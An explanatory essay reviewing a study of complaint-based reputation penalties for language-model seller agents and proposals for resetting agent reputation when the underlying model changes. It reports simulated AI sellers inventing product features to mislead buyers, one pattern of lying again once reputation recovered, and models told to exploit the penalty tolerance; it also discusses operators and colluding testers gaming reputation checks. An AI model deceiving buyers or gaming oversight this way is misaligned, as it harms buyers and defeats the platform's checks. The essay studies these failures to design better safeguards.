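Often no evaluator can tell whether a seller's claims are true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that sees only how many buyers complain. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake.

Their rule tolerates complaints up to a rate τ and penalises any excess:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ).

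Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. In Yang and colleagues' main setting, τ is about 0.075 and λ about 3.6, so the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. They make the penalty rise with reputation because they expect buyers to scrutinise trusted sellers less and complain less often when those sellers mislead them. A penalty that ignored reputation would then be weakest for the sellers with the most trust to exploit. But the platform can't measure this effect from complaints alone, so the value of λ is based on an assumption.

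The researchers tested the rule in simulated markets built from real product catalogues, each with 30 competing sellers. The sellers ran on four language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each seller saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing, and the researchers counted the features it invented. A formula generated the complaints.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 per cent without the tolerance and 91 to 96 per cent under four other penalty rules. This result is largely built into the design, because Yang and colleagues set τ above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The rule also protected buyers from dishonest sellers, partly by reducing those sellers' business.

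The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers invented. They became more honest only when the researchers also added a note to their instructions after each fall in reputation, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced either. With this note kept in memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general reminder to reflect, sent at the same times, had almost no effect.

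Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. But they also report that sellers who received the note in every round became honest even when lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note may explain much of the change. A platform usually can't add notes to the instructions of agents that other people run, and the penalty alone did little.

One result resembles a build-then-exploit cycle. When the note did not stay in a seller's memory, the seller was honest while its reputation was falling and began inventing features again once its reputation recovered. The sellers may not have planned this. They may have been reacting to the note, which came and went with the falls in reputation. A researcher could test which explanation is right by sending the note at random times.

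A seller that understood the rule could lie just enough to stay within the tolerance. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would cause buyers harm of 0.023, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their main setting. The harm would rise to 0.088 if only 30 per cent of misled buyers complained, and to 0.125 if mistaken complaints became four times as common. When they instructed language models to exploit the tolerance, the models lied far too much and lost their reputations.

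The rule fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. If buyers of a "clinically tested" cream never learn that no test took place, a penalty based on complaints cannot deter the claim. To set the tolerance, the platform also needs to know how often honest sellers receive complaints. Yang and colleagues estimate this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that nearly honest sellers are the largest group. This assumption may not hold in the kind of market they study, where sellers told to be honest still invented features in most of their listings.

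False complaints from rivals are another danger, especially for sellers with the best reputations, who face the heaviest penalties. Yang and colleagues did not test colluding sellers.

### When the model behind an agent changes

Mittal proposes that changing the model behind an agent should cancel the old evidence about that agent and trigger new tests. This would stop an operator from building a reputation with an expensive model and then milking it with a cheap one, but only if others find out about the change. Mittal also proposes that an agent's claims about its reliability should expire after a set period, such as thirty days.

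An operator that wants to milk its reputation won't announce that it has changed its agent's model. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer pointed out that the standard doesn't include the underlying model in an agent's signature. Mittal suggests that clients check for changes by mixing in tasks whose answers they already know. But an agent has to complete 59 of these tasks without a mistake before a client can be 95 per cent confident that the agent is right at least 95 per cent of the time. Honest operators who update their models every month would have to pass these tests again after each update, which gives them a reason to put off improvements.

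Cancelling old evidence can also help cheaters. An agent with a ruined score could switch to a new model, declare the change and start again with a clean record, as it could after an identity reset. A platform could prevent this by keeping two records. Evidence of ability would expire when the model is replaced, while evidence of fraud, such as keeping a payment without delivering, would stay with the operator. This again requires the operator to have a lasting identity.

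Mittal suggests that independent testers publish signed results that others can reproduce, so that each client doesn't have to run its own tests. These testers would deposit a bond, and clients would stop relying on those whose predictions turned out to be too favourable. Mittal concedes that a tester and an agent who collude can still profit until clients have seen enough results to notice. If nobody else can repeat a test, for instance because its questions are private, clients have to trust the tester.
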